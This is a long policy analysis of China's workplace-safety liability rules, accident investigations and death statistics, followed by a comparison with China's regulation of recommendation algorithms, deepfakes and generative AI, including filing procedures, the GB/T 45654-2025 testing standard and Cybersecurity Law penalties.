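The basic offence is breaking safety rules at work and so causing a major accident. Under the 2015 interpretation by China's highest court and prosecutors' office, one death, three serious injuries or a direct loss of 1 million yuan is enough for a sentence of up to three years. If three people die, those who bear the main responsibility face three to seven years. A more serious offence is forcing others to do dangerous work that breaks the rules, or organising dangerous work while knowingly leaving a major hazard in place. It carries up to five years, or at least five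 if the circumstances are especially bad. In the twelve-death example, a head who broke safety rules and bore the main responsibility could go to prison for three to seven years. A head who knew that gas was leaking and kept the line running could get at least five years.

The interpretation covers workers as well as the managers, investors and "actual controllers" who have a role in running the work, so an owner cannot avoid liability here by using a nominee either. If managers deliberately obstruct a rescue and someone dies as a result, they can be charged with intentional homicide.

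Articles 93, 94 and 96 of the Work Safety Law describe neglect by a company's head, other managers and safety staff. An English translation on a Chinese chemical-safety website makes the company ("the entity") criminally liable, but the Chinese text does not name the company as the one liable. The translation of Article 94 also makes the head's removal depend on a crime. In the Chinese text, neglect that leads to an accident is enough for removal, and prosecution is a separate step.

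Until 2021 the basic offence applied only after a disaster. As Conventus Law (2020) explained when the draft came out, casualties or other serious consequences had to occur before anyone was criminally liable. The eleventh amendment to the Criminal Law, in force since March 2021, added an offence of dangerous operations, with a sentence of up to one year, for which nobody needs to have been hurt. Breaking safety rules has to create a real danger of major casualties or other serious consequences, and the offender must have done one of three things:

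- disabled safety equipment that bears directly on production, such as monitors and alarms, or falsified its data;
- refused to obey an order to stop work or remove a danger, issued because of a major hazard;
- carried on a highly dangerous business, such as mining or storing dangerous goods, without the required approval.

The offence narrows the gap between the small inspection fine and the large accident penalty, but only for flagrant conduct. A head who never set up a risk-grading system would not commit it. Nor would a company that honestly but badly underestimated its risks, unless it also did one of the three things on the list.

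In 2022 a second interpretation from the same two bodies made it harder to evade stop orders. Pretending that a hazard is gone, or bribing someone to avoid the order, now counts as refusing to obey. The interpretation also lets prosecutors drop minor cases if the offender helps to remove the hazard, admits guilt and shows remorse. This makes sense if the aim is to get hazards fixed, though it may also teach companies that they can wait until they are caught. *轻罪治理实践下危险作业罪的认定兼论具体危险犯的结果归责*, a law journal article, warns that courts could criminalise many trivial violations, or could use the new offence to spare people who deserve a heavier charge.

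### The firms that certify safety

Companies hire specialist firms to carry out the safety assessments that mines, smelters and dangerous-goods projects need. These firms have a reason to please their clients, so Article 92 sets separate penalties for them. It distinguishes an inaccurate report (失实) from a false one (虚假). The same English translation uses "untruthful" for both.

A firm that issues an inaccurate report is suspended and fined 30,000 to 100,000 yuan. For a false report, officials confiscate the firm's illegal gains and fine it two to five times those gains if they total 100,000 yuan or more, or 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if they total less. The firm and the individuals responsible also lose their qualifications and may not do such work for five years, or for life in serious cases. If a false report causes harm, the firm is jointly liable with its client, so victims can claim from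 either.

Under the 2021 criminal amendment, assessors who deliberately provide false documents face up to five years in prison if the circumstances are serious. Earning 100,000 yuan from the fraud meets that threshold, even if no accident follows. The sentence rises to five to ten years if the false assessment concerns a major project affecting public safety and contributes to an especially heavy loss, such as an accident that kills three people.

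If a company supplies false data and the assessor did not mean to mislead, then under the 2022 interpretation the assessor has not committed the deliberate offence. But an assessor who was grossly careless can still go to prison for up to three years if serious consequences follow. This gives assessors a good reason to visit the plant and check what the client tells them.

### Punishing officials

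Article 90 requires demotion or dismissal for regulators who approve something that does not meet the legal conditions, ignore an unlicensed operator, fail to withdraw approval from a company that no longer qualifies, or find a major hazard and do not deal with it. Article 111 punishes officials who conceal an accident or report it late or falsely. Abuse of power and neglect of duty can also be crimes.

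One weakness is that an official who never visits a factory will not find its major hazards, and so cannot be penalized for ignoring them. Investigators would have to use the more general clause on neglect of duty and show which visit should have taken place.

People who are not safety regulators can also be held responsible. A 2001 State Council regulation made local government leaders answerable for failing to prevent the most serious accidents and required them to hold a meeting on prevention at least once a quarter. This gives a mayor a personal reason to care whether a chemical plant is safe, but also to hope that any accident stays in a lower tier.

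### Xiangshui and Panjin

On 21 March 2019 an explosion struck a chemical industrial park in Xiangshui, Jiangsu province. Xinhua's *State Council meeting stresses improving workplace safety* (2019) reports that the State Council discussed the investigation's findings on 13 November, at a meeting chaired by Premier Li Keqiang. The State Council classed the explosion as an extremely serious accident and concluded that some local governments and departments had not done enough to carry out their safety responsibilities. It also ordered a special crackdown on safety problems, especially in the production and management of hazardous chemicals, and called for the findings and punishments to be published promptly.

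The meeting took place 237 days after the explosion. For an accident in the top tier, the 2007 regulation allows at most 120 days for the report and 60 for the government to approve it. Technical tests don't count towards these limits and may account for the extra time, since a chemical explosion probably requires many. The company and its head were subject to an older, lighter scale of fines, under which the head could lose up to 80% of a year's income for neglect and the company up to 20 million yuan. The same explosion today could cost the head a full year's income and the company 100 million yuan.

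An explosion at Panjin Haoye Chemical, in Liaoning province, is close to the twelve-death example. On 15 January 2023 it killed 13 people, injured 35 and caused a direct loss of 87.99 million yuan (Zou, 2024, *Panjin officials punished after chemical plant explosion*). On the ministry's present scale, which came into force a year after the explosion, 13 deaths would mean a company fine of 4 to 6 million yuan, and the loss would mean one of 6 to 10 million. Without the multiplier, even the highest of these fines is about a ninth of the direct loss.

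The authorities disciplined 48 officials over the explosion, including Panjin's Party chief and its mayor. The punishments ranged from a talking-to to removal from office. The authorities published the investigation report on 28 October 2024, more than 21 months after the explosion, although the regulation allows at most 135 days, plus time for tests, to investigate a serious accident and approve the report. The delay postponed the punishments, and other chemical plants may have been running with the same fault while they waited to learn what had gone wrong.

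## Has the system made work in China safer?

China's official count of workplace deaths peaked at about 140,000 in 2002 and fell to 27,100 by 2020. It dropped below 20,000 for the first time in 2024, according to Huanqiu's *2025年我国重特大事故为个位数 今年将深化重点行业领域全链条专项整治*. The National Bureau of Statistics of China put the 2025 count at 18,261 in its *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Disasters have become rarer too. The Xuancheng bureau counted 140 accidents in the top two tiers in 2001 and 16 in 2020. In 2025 there were nine, which killed 129 people, according to China Daily. The decline continued in the first quarter of 2026, when 3,122 people died or went missing, 23% fewer than a year earlier, according to Jiang (2026), *China reports significant drop in workplace accidents, deaths in Q1*.

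By these numbers, deaths have fallen by 87% since the peak. Work in China has become much safer, but by less than that figure suggests, and the responsibility system accounts for only part of the improvement.

### What the total counts

The older totals included ordinary road crashes. *Where Are the Missing Dead?* (Liu, 2023) notes that official documents as late as 2006 listed transport, including road traffic, as one of six kinds of work-safety accident. Police recorded about 109,000 road deaths in 2002, more than three-quarters of that year's work-safety total of 140,000.

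The total no longer includes most road deaths. The statistics bureau reports 1.25 road deaths for every 10,000 vehicles in 2025, and China has more than 400 million motor vehicles, so at least 50,000 people must have died on the roads that year. That is nearly three times the official toll for all workplace accidents. Presumably the total now includes only crashes that happen during work, such as those of lorry drivers making deliveries.

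Excluding road crashes, the 2002 toll was about 31,000, and it has fallen by about two-fifths since then. This comparison is still rough, because the old total also included deaths in fires and on railways, and the new one probably still includes some drivers. Officials nevertheless cite the larger fall. The Xuancheng bureau compared the 2002 and 2020 figures, reported a drop of 80.6%, and said the Work Safety Law had played an important part.

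### Coal mines, and other reasons for the fall

Coal mining allows a cleaner comparison, because a miner's death underground has counted as a work-safety death throughout. *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2011) reports that at least 3,598 coal miners died in 2007. In 2025 the official rate was 0.045 deaths per million tonnes, which implies slightly more than 200 deaths at China's current output of a little under 5 billion tonnes a year. Deaths fell by about 94% while output rose by well over half.

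Underreporting could explain the whole fall in reported coal-mine deaths only if mines concealed about sixteen deaths for every one they report. *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record* (Wright, 2021) reviewed the official data and concluded that safety had almost certainly improved remarkably.

The fall in deaths is easier to establish than its cause. Wright thinks China's economic development, changes in the labour market and the financial health of the coal industry played an important role. Miners with other job offers can refuse the most dangerous pits, and profitable mines can afford ventilation. But Wright also considers the state's commitment and policies central, at least to how fast and how far deaths fell.

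One of those policies was to close small mines. By early 2019 the average Chinese coal mine could produce 920,000 tonnes a year, and large mines supplied about 80% of output, according to official figures that Wright cites. Big mines can use machines where small ones use people, so fewer workers are exposed to roof collapses. Closures and mechanisation count in the government's favour, but they are little evidence of whether the Work Safety Law's method works, because a county can close a dangerous mine whether or not its manager fears a fine.

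Deaths also fell because workers moved to safer jobs. In the early 2000s, coal mining employed less than 4% of industrial workers but accounted for over 45% of industrial deaths. If half the miners had left for ordinary factory jobs, industrial deaths would have fallen by about a fifth without any mine becoming safer.

### Death ceilings and promotions

Since 2004 the central government has given each province a "death ceiling", which the province divides among its cities. Until then, *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) explains, provincial officials had won promotion mainly by delivering economic growth. In 2005 Guangdong became the first province to adopt a "no safety, no promotion" policy, which made the promotion of safety regulators and other local officials depend on staying within the ceiling. Other provinces followed slowly, and by mid-2014, 11 of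 the 31 still had no such policy.

As deaths approach the ceiling, officials have as much reason to leave further deaths out of their reports as to prevent them. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), by the same two economists, compared the deaths that provinces reported with their ceilings. Accidents depend partly on chance, so a province with a ceiling of 500 should end the year with 505 deaths about as often as with 495. Instead, reported totals clustered just below the ceiling and were much rarer just above it.

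This is strong evidence that officials controlled the reported number of deaths, but it does not show how. An official who had reached 490 deaths by November could press companies not to report any more, or could order the province's mines to stop work until January, which would save lives at least until they reopened. Liu describes the data as quarterly provincial counts from 2005 to 2012. They start after the ceilings were introduced, so they cannot be used to measure what changed at that point. The economists also found larger falls in provinces that gave city officials their own safety incentives, which would be expected whether officials were hiding deaths or preventing them.

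Liu's data cover 13,350 fatal accidents from before and after 2004, between July 2000 and December 2005. They come from a private website whose entries match the safety regulator's. Liu compared the change in provinces under the new incentive with the change in a control group over the same period, so that a nationwide trend would not be mistaken for an effect of the ceilings. Reported deaths fell by 33.8% relative to the control group. Liu attributes the whole decline to sectors where officials could not monitor what their colleagues reported. Road deaths, which Liu analysed separately, showed no measurable change, while deaths in all other sectors fell by about 42%.

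Liu attributes the pattern to officials reporting more truthfully when their peers can check on them. One office can conceal a roof fall in a remote mine more easily than a crash on a public highway. But a province can also do more to prevent mine accidents than traffic accidents, so a real improvement in mining safety would produce much the same pattern.

Liu found that two-death accidents also became rarer, which counts against the simplest kind of falsification, leaving a victim out of the report. An accident with three deaths attracts more attention from higher authorities than one with two, so officials who falsified reports this way would have increased the number of recorded two-death accidents. If officials were cheating, they were probably hiding whole accidents.

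Liu's records also have large gaps. They contain about 43,000 deaths over five and a half years, less than a third of the official toll for 2002 alone. Coal mines account for more than half of the recorded accidents. When Liu analysed the same data month by month, the fall in deaths outside road traffic shrank to about 16% and the overall effect disappeared. Liu suspects missing entries are a major reason for the difference.

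### Companies with friends in government

Fisman and Wang's 2015 study covers 276 listed firms in mining, oil, metals, chemicals and construction, which had 1,332 deaths between 2008 and 2013. They count a firm as politically connected if one of its top executives used to be mayor or vice-mayor of the city where it is based, or held a provincial or central government post of at least that rank. Connected firms had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at the others. After allowing for other differences, Fisman and Wang estimate that the death rate at connected firms was two to three times as high.

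Connected firms tend to be larger, and the state tends to own more of them. So Fisman and Wang also looked at firms where a connected executive arrived or left during the period, and found that the same firm had a higher death rate while it employed one. Fixed differences between firms, such as deeper mines, can't explain this result. But it could still arise if firms hired connected executives just as they took on more dangerous work.

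Lax inspection is a likely explanation. In years without a death, Fisman and Wang found no public reports of major safety violations at connected firms, while the rate at comparable unconnected firms was just under 5%. In years with a death, the rates were the same. Investors seem to have noticed that connected firms lose their protection after a fatal accident. In the 30 trading days after one, the shares of connected firms fell by as much as 9% relative to those of other firms. A year later, firms with deaths were less likely to employ a connected executive.

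So connected firms had more accidents even though they had a lot to lose from one. This casts doubt on whether the threat of punishment can make up for missing inspections, although penalties were lighter then than they are now. The number of violations is also uncertain, because firms did not have to disclose them and Fisman and Wang had to rely on newspapers.

Promotion rules appear to have helped. When provinces adopted "no safety, no promotion", death rates fell, mainly at connected firms. Pollution fines at those firms also fell, which Fisman and Wang interpret as officials possibly replacing leniency on safety with leniency on pollution. They treat both results as suggestive, since provinces chose whether to adopt the rule and those that depended heavily on coal were more likely to do so. As with the ceilings, the reported deaths are also open to doubt, because officials who are penalised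 for deaths have a reason to under-report them.

Jia and Nie found that local ties also mattered for safety in state-owned coal mines. In March 1998 the central government handed management of its key coal mines to the provinces, and in February 2001 it took safety supervision back. Jia and Nie compared death rates in those three years with rates in 1995 to 1997 and 2001 to 2005. Deaths per tonne of coal rose sharply while the provinces were in charge. They rose most where the vice-governor responsible for safety was a native of the province, and death rates there were about double those under outsiders.

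Jia and Nie found no difference before 1998 to suggest that Beijing had sent native vice-governors to provinces that were already dangerous. The figures are also more likely to understate the effect than to exaggerate it, because a vice-governor on good terms with mine owners could also help them hide deaths. Jia and Nie's published version (2017) is worded more cautiously, describing decentralisation as "correlated with" higher death rates. Neither version tests the effect of making company heads personally liable. The lesson is about who oversees the supervisors, and both changes of command, in 1998 and 2001, came before the Work Safety Law.

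### Accidents that nobody reports

Jia and Nie built a model of the bargain between a mine and a local official that is useful for thinking about concealment. The official lets the mine use a cheaper, more dangerous method in return for bribes and tax revenue. If the public learns of an accident, the official loses a career worth *R*. The expected loss is

*m* × *p* × *R*

where *p* is the chance that the dangerous method causes an accident and *m* is the chance that the accident comes to light. In the model *m* depends on the press. Provinces with more newspapers per person did have lower death rates, although Jia and Nie call this finding very preliminary.

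Heavier punishment raises *R*, but officials have some control over *m*, and they will try harder to keep it low when they have more to lose. If a new law doubles *R* and officials respond by halving *m*, the deterrent does not change, but the statistics look better.

Officials have covered up deaths to keep the official toll low. In July 2001 a flood killed 81 miners in Nandan county, Guangxi, and local officials helped the mine owner hide it. The head of the county was later found to have taken 3.21 million yuan in bribes over the previous two years. Hiding that many deaths would be much harder now that nearly everyone carries a phone, but a single death is easier to hide, especially if the company pays the family to keep quiet.

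Most deaths in the national total come from accidents that kill one person. In 2025 the nine accidents in the top two tiers caused 129 of 18,261 deaths, or 0.7%. There were more than 19,800 accidents, so the average accident killed fewer than one person. The official trend therefore depends almost entirely on small accidents, which are the easiest to hide and the least likely to bring in investigators from outside the county.

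Firms report more of their deaths when hiding them is penalised more heavily. When stricter disclosure rules took effect in 2008, the share of firms in Fisman and Wang's sample that reported at least one death rose eightfold from the year before. Those firms cannot have become eight times as dangerous in a year, so most of the companies with deaths in 2007 must have kept them from the public. Researchers cannot tell how much the current fines for concealment have changed behaviour at small private firms, because those firms publish no annual reports to check.

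The evidence suggests that deaths really did fall by a large amount, although some were not reported. Secrecy cannot explain the change in coal mining and is unlikely to explain why most large disasters have disappeared. It could easily explain part of the fall in small accidents, especially where an official was close to a ceiling. The studies provide stronger evidence for holding officials liable than for holding company heads liable, and none of them isolates the effect of fining a manager a share of a year's income.

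### Inspection on paper

Major accidents often expose faults that should have been obvious beforehand. The Jinshangou coal mine in Chongqing, where an explosion killed 33 miners in 2016, had a licence. Sixth Tone's *Casualties of China's Coal Addiction* reported that investigators found the mine had dug more than 100 metres below the permitted depth, kept none of the compulsory production records and had no safety monitoring system. Two people told Sixth Tone that it had produced under 60,000 tonnes in 2015, less than the minimum that Chongqing required of its mines. Police arrested 11 managers and the mine closed permanently. An inspector who had gone underground, or even just asked for the production records, could have closed it earlier.

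A building in Changsha collapsed in April 2022 and killed 54 people, about two weeks after a testing firm had certified the guesthouse inside it as safe. Police arrested the firm's staff on suspicion of issuing a false report. The Panjin and Linli explosions also happened at sites that officials already supervised.

The emergency ministry has been running a three-year campaign since 2024 to find major hazards before they kill anyone. Inspectors found 4.9 major hazards per thousand inspections at the start of 2024 and 87.7 by the end of 2025, according to Huanqiu. Workplaces did not become eighteen times as dangerous in two years, so earlier inspections probably missed many hazards, and inspectors under pressure to produce results probably now label as "major" some faults they used to pass over. The missed hazards would reflect badly on a system that had required hazard inspections since 2014.

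Companies' own checks accounted for 53.4% of the major hazards found, up from 36.9%, and staff reported more than 12 million hazards of all kinds within their firms. Dual prevention is meant to produce these results. But a company can meet a reporting target by reporting minor problems such as loose handrails and expired fire extinguishers, and the number of reports doesn't show how many hazards were fixed.

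China Daily's *Safety risks at the workplace under scrutiny* (2026) reported that prosecutors also charged 16,648 people with workplace-safety crimes between January 2023 and June 2026. That is about 4,800 a year, so most accidents lead to no prosecution. Even if every defendant had been involved in a different accident, only roughly one accident in four would have led to charges. The true share must be lower, since several people often face charges over the same accident and some face them when no accident has happened.

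### Since the 2021 amendment

Deaths fell by about a third between 2020 and 2025, when the heavier fines, the duty for every post and the offence of dangerous operations all took effect. The timing is encouraging because the Xuancheng bureau wrote in 2021 that the long decline had begun to level off and that the slightest carelessness could cause major accidents to rebound.

It is difficult to tell whether the amended law itself made work safer. It took effect nationwide on the same day, so there are no unaffected provinces to compare. Pandemic lockdowns then closed many workplaces in 2022, and a long property slump took workers off building sites, which are among the most dangerous places to work. The hazard campaign began in 2024, before anyone could have measured the effect of the amendment alone. A fair test would need to compare companies whose heads stood to lose a lot under the new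 fines with similar companies whose heads did not, using death counts that did not come from the companies or their local officials, such as hospital or insurance records.

In April 2026 the ministry's spokeswoman, Shen Zhanli, reported the 23% fall in deaths but warned at the same news conference that illegal production was increasing again in mining, chemicals and fireworks. Illegal workshops are the hardest for this system to reach, since they have no safety department, keep no hazard records and have strong reason to hide accidents.

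## Which of these duties appear in China's rules for algorithms and generative AI?

China's rules for algorithms and generative AI place primary responsibility on the company and require it to assess itself, as the Work Safety Law does. They impose far less on the people who run it. No rule fines managers a share of their income, and the nearest thing to an industry ban applies only to mishandling personal data. The main texts are four ministry measures, issued between 2021 and 2026, and the Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature amended in October 2025.

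### Recommendation algorithms and deepfakes

The algorithm recommendation provisions (互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定) took effect in March 2022. They cover services that use algorithms to select, rank, filter or generate information for users, and platforms that use them to dispatch work. Article 7 requires providers to carry out their "primary responsibility for algorithm security" (算法安全主体责任). They must set up internal systems for reviewing how their algorithms work, and for ethics, data security, safety monitoring and emergencies, among other things. They must also employ enough specialists for the size of their service. Article 8 requires them to regularly review their algorithms, models, data and results.

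No article mentions the head of the company or any other individual. The provisions forbid models that lead users into addiction or overspending and require providers to review "regularly", but they set no interval, scoring method or pass mark. Under dual prevention, a company grades its own risks, whereas Article 23 has regulators grade providers by criteria such as the number of users and how much the algorithm interferes with what users do.

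If a company neglects these duties, officials first warn or publicly criticise it and order it to correct the problem. They suspend its information updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan only if it refuses or the case is serious. A company that uses false documents to register its algorithm faces the same range of fines. The fine does not rise with the harm done, and even the maximum is trivial for a large platform.

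Article 20 comes closest to ordinary work safety. It requires platforms that dispatch workers, such as food-delivery companies, to protect the workers' pay and rest and to improve the algorithms that set their orders, hours and penalties. This could prevent injuries among riders who rush to meet an algorithm's deadlines. But the provisions set no fine for breaking this rule and leave officials to act under other laws.

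The deep synthesis provisions (互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定) followed in January 2023. They cover tools that generate or alter text, voices, faces, video and virtual scenes. They give companies primary responsibility for "information security", and the main duties are to verify users' identities, check inputs and outputs, and label content that could mislead the public. The provisions also bind "technical supporters", firms that supply the technology for another company's service, so a company that builds a model has duties even if another company runs the app. If the model or template can edit faces or voices, or produce scenes that touch on national security, its supplier must assess its security or hire a specialist firm to do so.

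When officials find a relatively large risk, they can make the company suspend new accounts or other services until it has "eliminated hidden dangers" (消除隐患). Work-safety law uses the same word, 隐患, for hazards. The provisions name no individual and set no fines of their own. They refer officials to other laws and require heavier punishment when the consequences are serious.

### Filing an algorithm

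Providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" (舆论属性或者社会动员能力) must register their algorithms with the CAC within ten working days of launching the service. The algorithm rules do not define this phrase. The law firm Han Kun, in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), advises reading it broadly. Any service open to unspecified users, or with a comment function, may qualify.

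A company in Guangzhou launching a short-video app that recommends clips would file in two stages, according to the city's official filing guide. It first registers itself and, once officials approve that, registers the algorithm and the products that use it. It needs four main documents.

To register an algorithm, a company must submit a pledge (承诺书) vouching for its filing and a statement on how it carries out its primary responsibility for algorithm security. According to Han Kun, the statement has to describe the company's organisation, internal rules and safety measures in some detail. The company must also name an algorithm security responsible person (算法安全责任人), the only individual in the process whom the CAC can telephone. The algorithm provisions set no list of duties and no personal penalty for this person, and they do not require the company to choose its chief executive for the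 role.

The third document is the self-assessment report, which covers the algorithm itself. The fourth is a public summary of the algorithm's basic principle, how it runs, and where and why the company uses it. Only this summary is meant for publication, so researchers cannot read the self-assessment to judge its quality.

If the documents are complete, the authorities must register the algorithm within 30 working days and publish a filing number, which the app displays. Han Kun found in 2023 that the process usually took two to three months because officials often asked for corrections. As the provisions are worded, an algorithm with a complete but poor self-assessment should still get a number. Officials can inspect the service separately and order improvements.

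### Approval for generative AI

The Interim Measures for generative AI (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法), in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. Article 4 forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene, or both false and harmful. It also requires providers to prevent discrimination and respect intellectual property. Most of these duties concern what the model produces, and the measures do not make any individual responsible for meeting them.

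Under Article 17, services that can shape opinion need both an algorithm filing and a security assessment. The assessment follows "relevant state provisions", which Han Kun explains can in practice mean separate requirements from the CAC, the police and the industry ministry. Under joint CAC and police rules from 2018, the company assesses itself and is responsible for the result. It must do a new assessment when it launches a service, when new technology significantly changes the service, or when the spread of illegal content shows that existing safeguards do not work. This last requirement is similar to the rule that a water-project contractor must reassess its risks after an accident.

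The CAC's April 2023 draft included fines, but the final text dropped them. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) explains that where no other law sets a penalty, officials first push the company to correct the problem. If it refuses or the breach is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. Dropping the fines weakened the rule less than it seems, because a suspension could cost the company behind a popular chatbot far more than a 100,000-yuan fine.

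The CAC has also added a separate, much more demanding filing for generative AI on top of the algorithm filing. A company that wants to offer its own model to the public gets a form from the provincial cyberspace office and prepares a safety assessment report, a user agreement, a privacy policy, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also provides test accounts, some with its extra moderation layer and some without, so officials can see how much of the model's good behaviour comes from that layer.

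The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model, and the national office does both again. A company that fails must revise its documents or adjust its model before trying again. Services that only call a model someone else has filed go through a lighter process called registration (登记), which does not require a safety assessment report.

This is in effect an approval requirement. Ordinary Chinese factories face nothing comparable, and the nearest equivalent in work safety is the design review for mines and dangerous-goods projects. The tests also let the CAC check for itself whether a company's self-assessment is accurate, which most work-safety inspectors cannot do.

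### What scholars say about filing

Chinese legal scholars disagree about what filing is. In *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (2025), 刘田龙, of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argues that this dispute gets in the way of applying the system properly. A filing informs the government of an activity, whereas a licence permits it, and China's Administrative Licensing Law does not let ministries create licences through their own measures. If the generative AI filing is really a licence, its legal basis is weak, and a company refused a filing number would have a stronger case for challenging the refusal. 刘田龙 proposes treating filing as a factual act that grants no rights, which fits the algorithm filing better than the two rounds of testing for chatbots.

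The same article criticises the unclear limits on what companies must submit and the lack of a proper system for disclosing it. A company that does not know how much detail officials want has reason to copy a filing that already passed.

Another article, *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, puts more of the blame on the authorities, arguing that they do not fully perform their duties in the filing process, that the rules need work and that supporting systems are missing. It proposes giving officials clear duties to receive and check documents and tell companies what is missing, followed by random inspections and supervision based on each company's credit record. Random inspections would probably help most, because a filing describes a system on the day the company submits it, and developers often change their models.

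### What the national standard tests

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and supports the filing process. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Some of the companies the standard covers helped draft it, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

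The "T" in the number means the standard is recommended, not mandatory. Jia Kai, a governance scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, noted that its 2024 forerunner was also voluntary, and thought the forerunner's effect would depend on how regulators, developers and outside assessors used it. Companies still have good reason to follow the standard, because officials consult it when deciding on their filings. CSET is unsure how enforceable the stricter parts are, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

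The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern "socialist core values", from subversion to pornography, and nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern other people's rights, including their physical and mental health. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine or automatic control. The main tests are these:

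| What assessors test | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each kind of data (text, images and so on) | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each kind | 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
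| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | no more than 5% refused |

The questions come from banks that must be updated at least once a month. The main bank needs at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the others. The last test in the table prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. Its topics include China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", and the model has to give acceptable answers about them.

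Companies must also vet each source of training data and reject any in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. They must check their models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), keep training systems separate from the systems that serve users, and reassess safety after an important update.

The numbers make the standard more precise than most factory risk assessments, since two assessors with the same answers should get similar scores. But a single pass rate doesn't show which risks the model failed on. If the main bank holds 2,000 questions and only the minimum 20 concern harm to a person's health, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. The model could answer all ten dangerously and still score 99%. The AI standard has no equivalent of the water ministry's list of dangers that count as major regardless of their score.

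The standard calls for companies to put a specific person in charge of only one subject, intellectual property. Assessors interview that person to check that they understand the job. The standard does not call for a specific person in charge of safety as a whole.

### Research that the public never sees

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The April 2023 draft had covered "research and development" as well as use, if the product was for the public. Han Kun's commentary on the final text, *平衡与发展* (2023), says the exemption greatly lightens the burden on companies during model development and reassures those that use AI only for their own office work.

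The boundary is less clear than the article suggests. In its analysis of filing, Han Kun warns that a test version with many users, or a product sold to businesses that use it to serve the public, may count as a public service. The measures also cover foreign services that serve people in China.

A laboratory in Hangzhou might train a model more capable than any it sells and have its engineers use it to write code for its successor. The Interim Measures would not require the laboratory to file or assess that model. Assessors would examine its training data and records under the measures only if the laboratory later opened the model to the public.

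The exemption makes sense for rules that mainly aim to keep forbidden content from the public, and it spares universities from filing every experiment. It makes less sense for dangers that exist before launch, such as theft of the model or misuse by an employee. Under the Work Safety Law, a mine operator's duties begin while the mine is still under construction.

Ten government departments have issued newer measures on the ethics review of AI (人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法), which took effect on 2 April 2026 and may cover research done before any product exists. In Geopolitechs' unofficial translation, *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, the measures' title refers to "artificial intelligence science and technology activities", which should include such research. According to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), the measures turn abstract principles into procedures that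 companies can carry out and others can check. Geopolitechs also says they let companies buy ethics review from outside, as factories do with safety services.

### What the Cybersecurity Law adds

The Cybersecurity Law applies to owners and managers of networks and to providers of network services, so it covers the Hangzhou laboratory even if the laboratory offers nothing to the public. As a statute, it can also set heavier penalties. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) translates the version in force since January 2026.

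Article 20, the new article on AI, commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power and to strengthening risk assessment and supervision, but it gives developers no duties. The older articles do impose duties. Article 23 requires every network operator to name people responsible for cybersecurity, set up a responsibility system, keep logs for at least six months and protect its data from leaks and theft. Operators of critical infrastructure must also run background checks on the people they name and test their networks' security at least once a year.

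Article 61 sets the fines for failing in these duties, and they rise with the damage:

| Situation | Fine on the company (yuan) | Fine on each person directly responsible (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Officials find the failure | warning, and possibly 10,000 to 50,000 | none |
| The company refuses to correct it, or harm follows | 50,000 to 500,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Severe consequences, such as a large-scale data leak | 500,000 to 2 million | 50,000 to 200,000 |
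| Exceptionally severe consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions | 2 million to 10 million | 200,000 to 1 million |

The first row gives the fines for ordinary operators; fines for operators of critical infrastructure start higher. Article 69 sets similar fines for failing to remove prohibited content, and also lets officials close the service or revoke its licence.

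This is the closest counterpart to the four accident tiers in any of the rules. But the steps have no numerical thresholds, and the examples are leaks and failures, not deaths or injuries. Officials have to decide what "large-scale" means, whereas a factory can determine its tier from the number of deaths. It is also unclear whether the theft of a model's weights would count as a "large-scale data leak". The weights are data on a network, so the text could cover them, but legislators were probably thinking of customers' records.

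The amendment raised the personal fines. A Beijing police penalty table based on the old law gives 5,000 to 50,000 yuan for a manager whose company refused to correct a failure, half the present range. Even the new maximum is low for a rich executive. After an accident in the top tier, a company head who earned 20 million yuan would be fined the full amount under the Work Safety Law. Under the Cybersecurity Law, the same person would be fined at most 1 million yuan, and only if officials found them directly responsible. That condition applies to people close to the failure, so it might not cover a chief executive who left security to a deputy and never asked about it, even though work-safety law punishes that kind of neglect.

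The Personal Information Protection Law, which the AI measures also cite, sets harsher penalties. For serious violations, Article 66 allows a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the company's turnover, which for a very large company could exceed the Work Safety Law's maximum of 100 million yuan. The article also allows fines of up to 1 million yuan for the people directly responsible and lets officials bar them for a period from senior posts in related companies. A developer could face these penalties for training on people's private messages without consent, but not for releasing a model that helps someone make a weapon.

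The Cybersecurity Law bans people who attack networks, or help others to do so, from cybersecurity management and key network posts for five years, or for life after a criminal penalty. The ban does not cover managers who only neglected security. Under the Criminal Law, the people responsible at a network provider can be imprisoned for up to three years if the provider refuses an official order to correct a failure and the refusal leads to results such as the mass spread of illegal content. The failure must breach a duty set by a law or a State Council regulation, so breaking a ministry's AI measure is not enough by itself.

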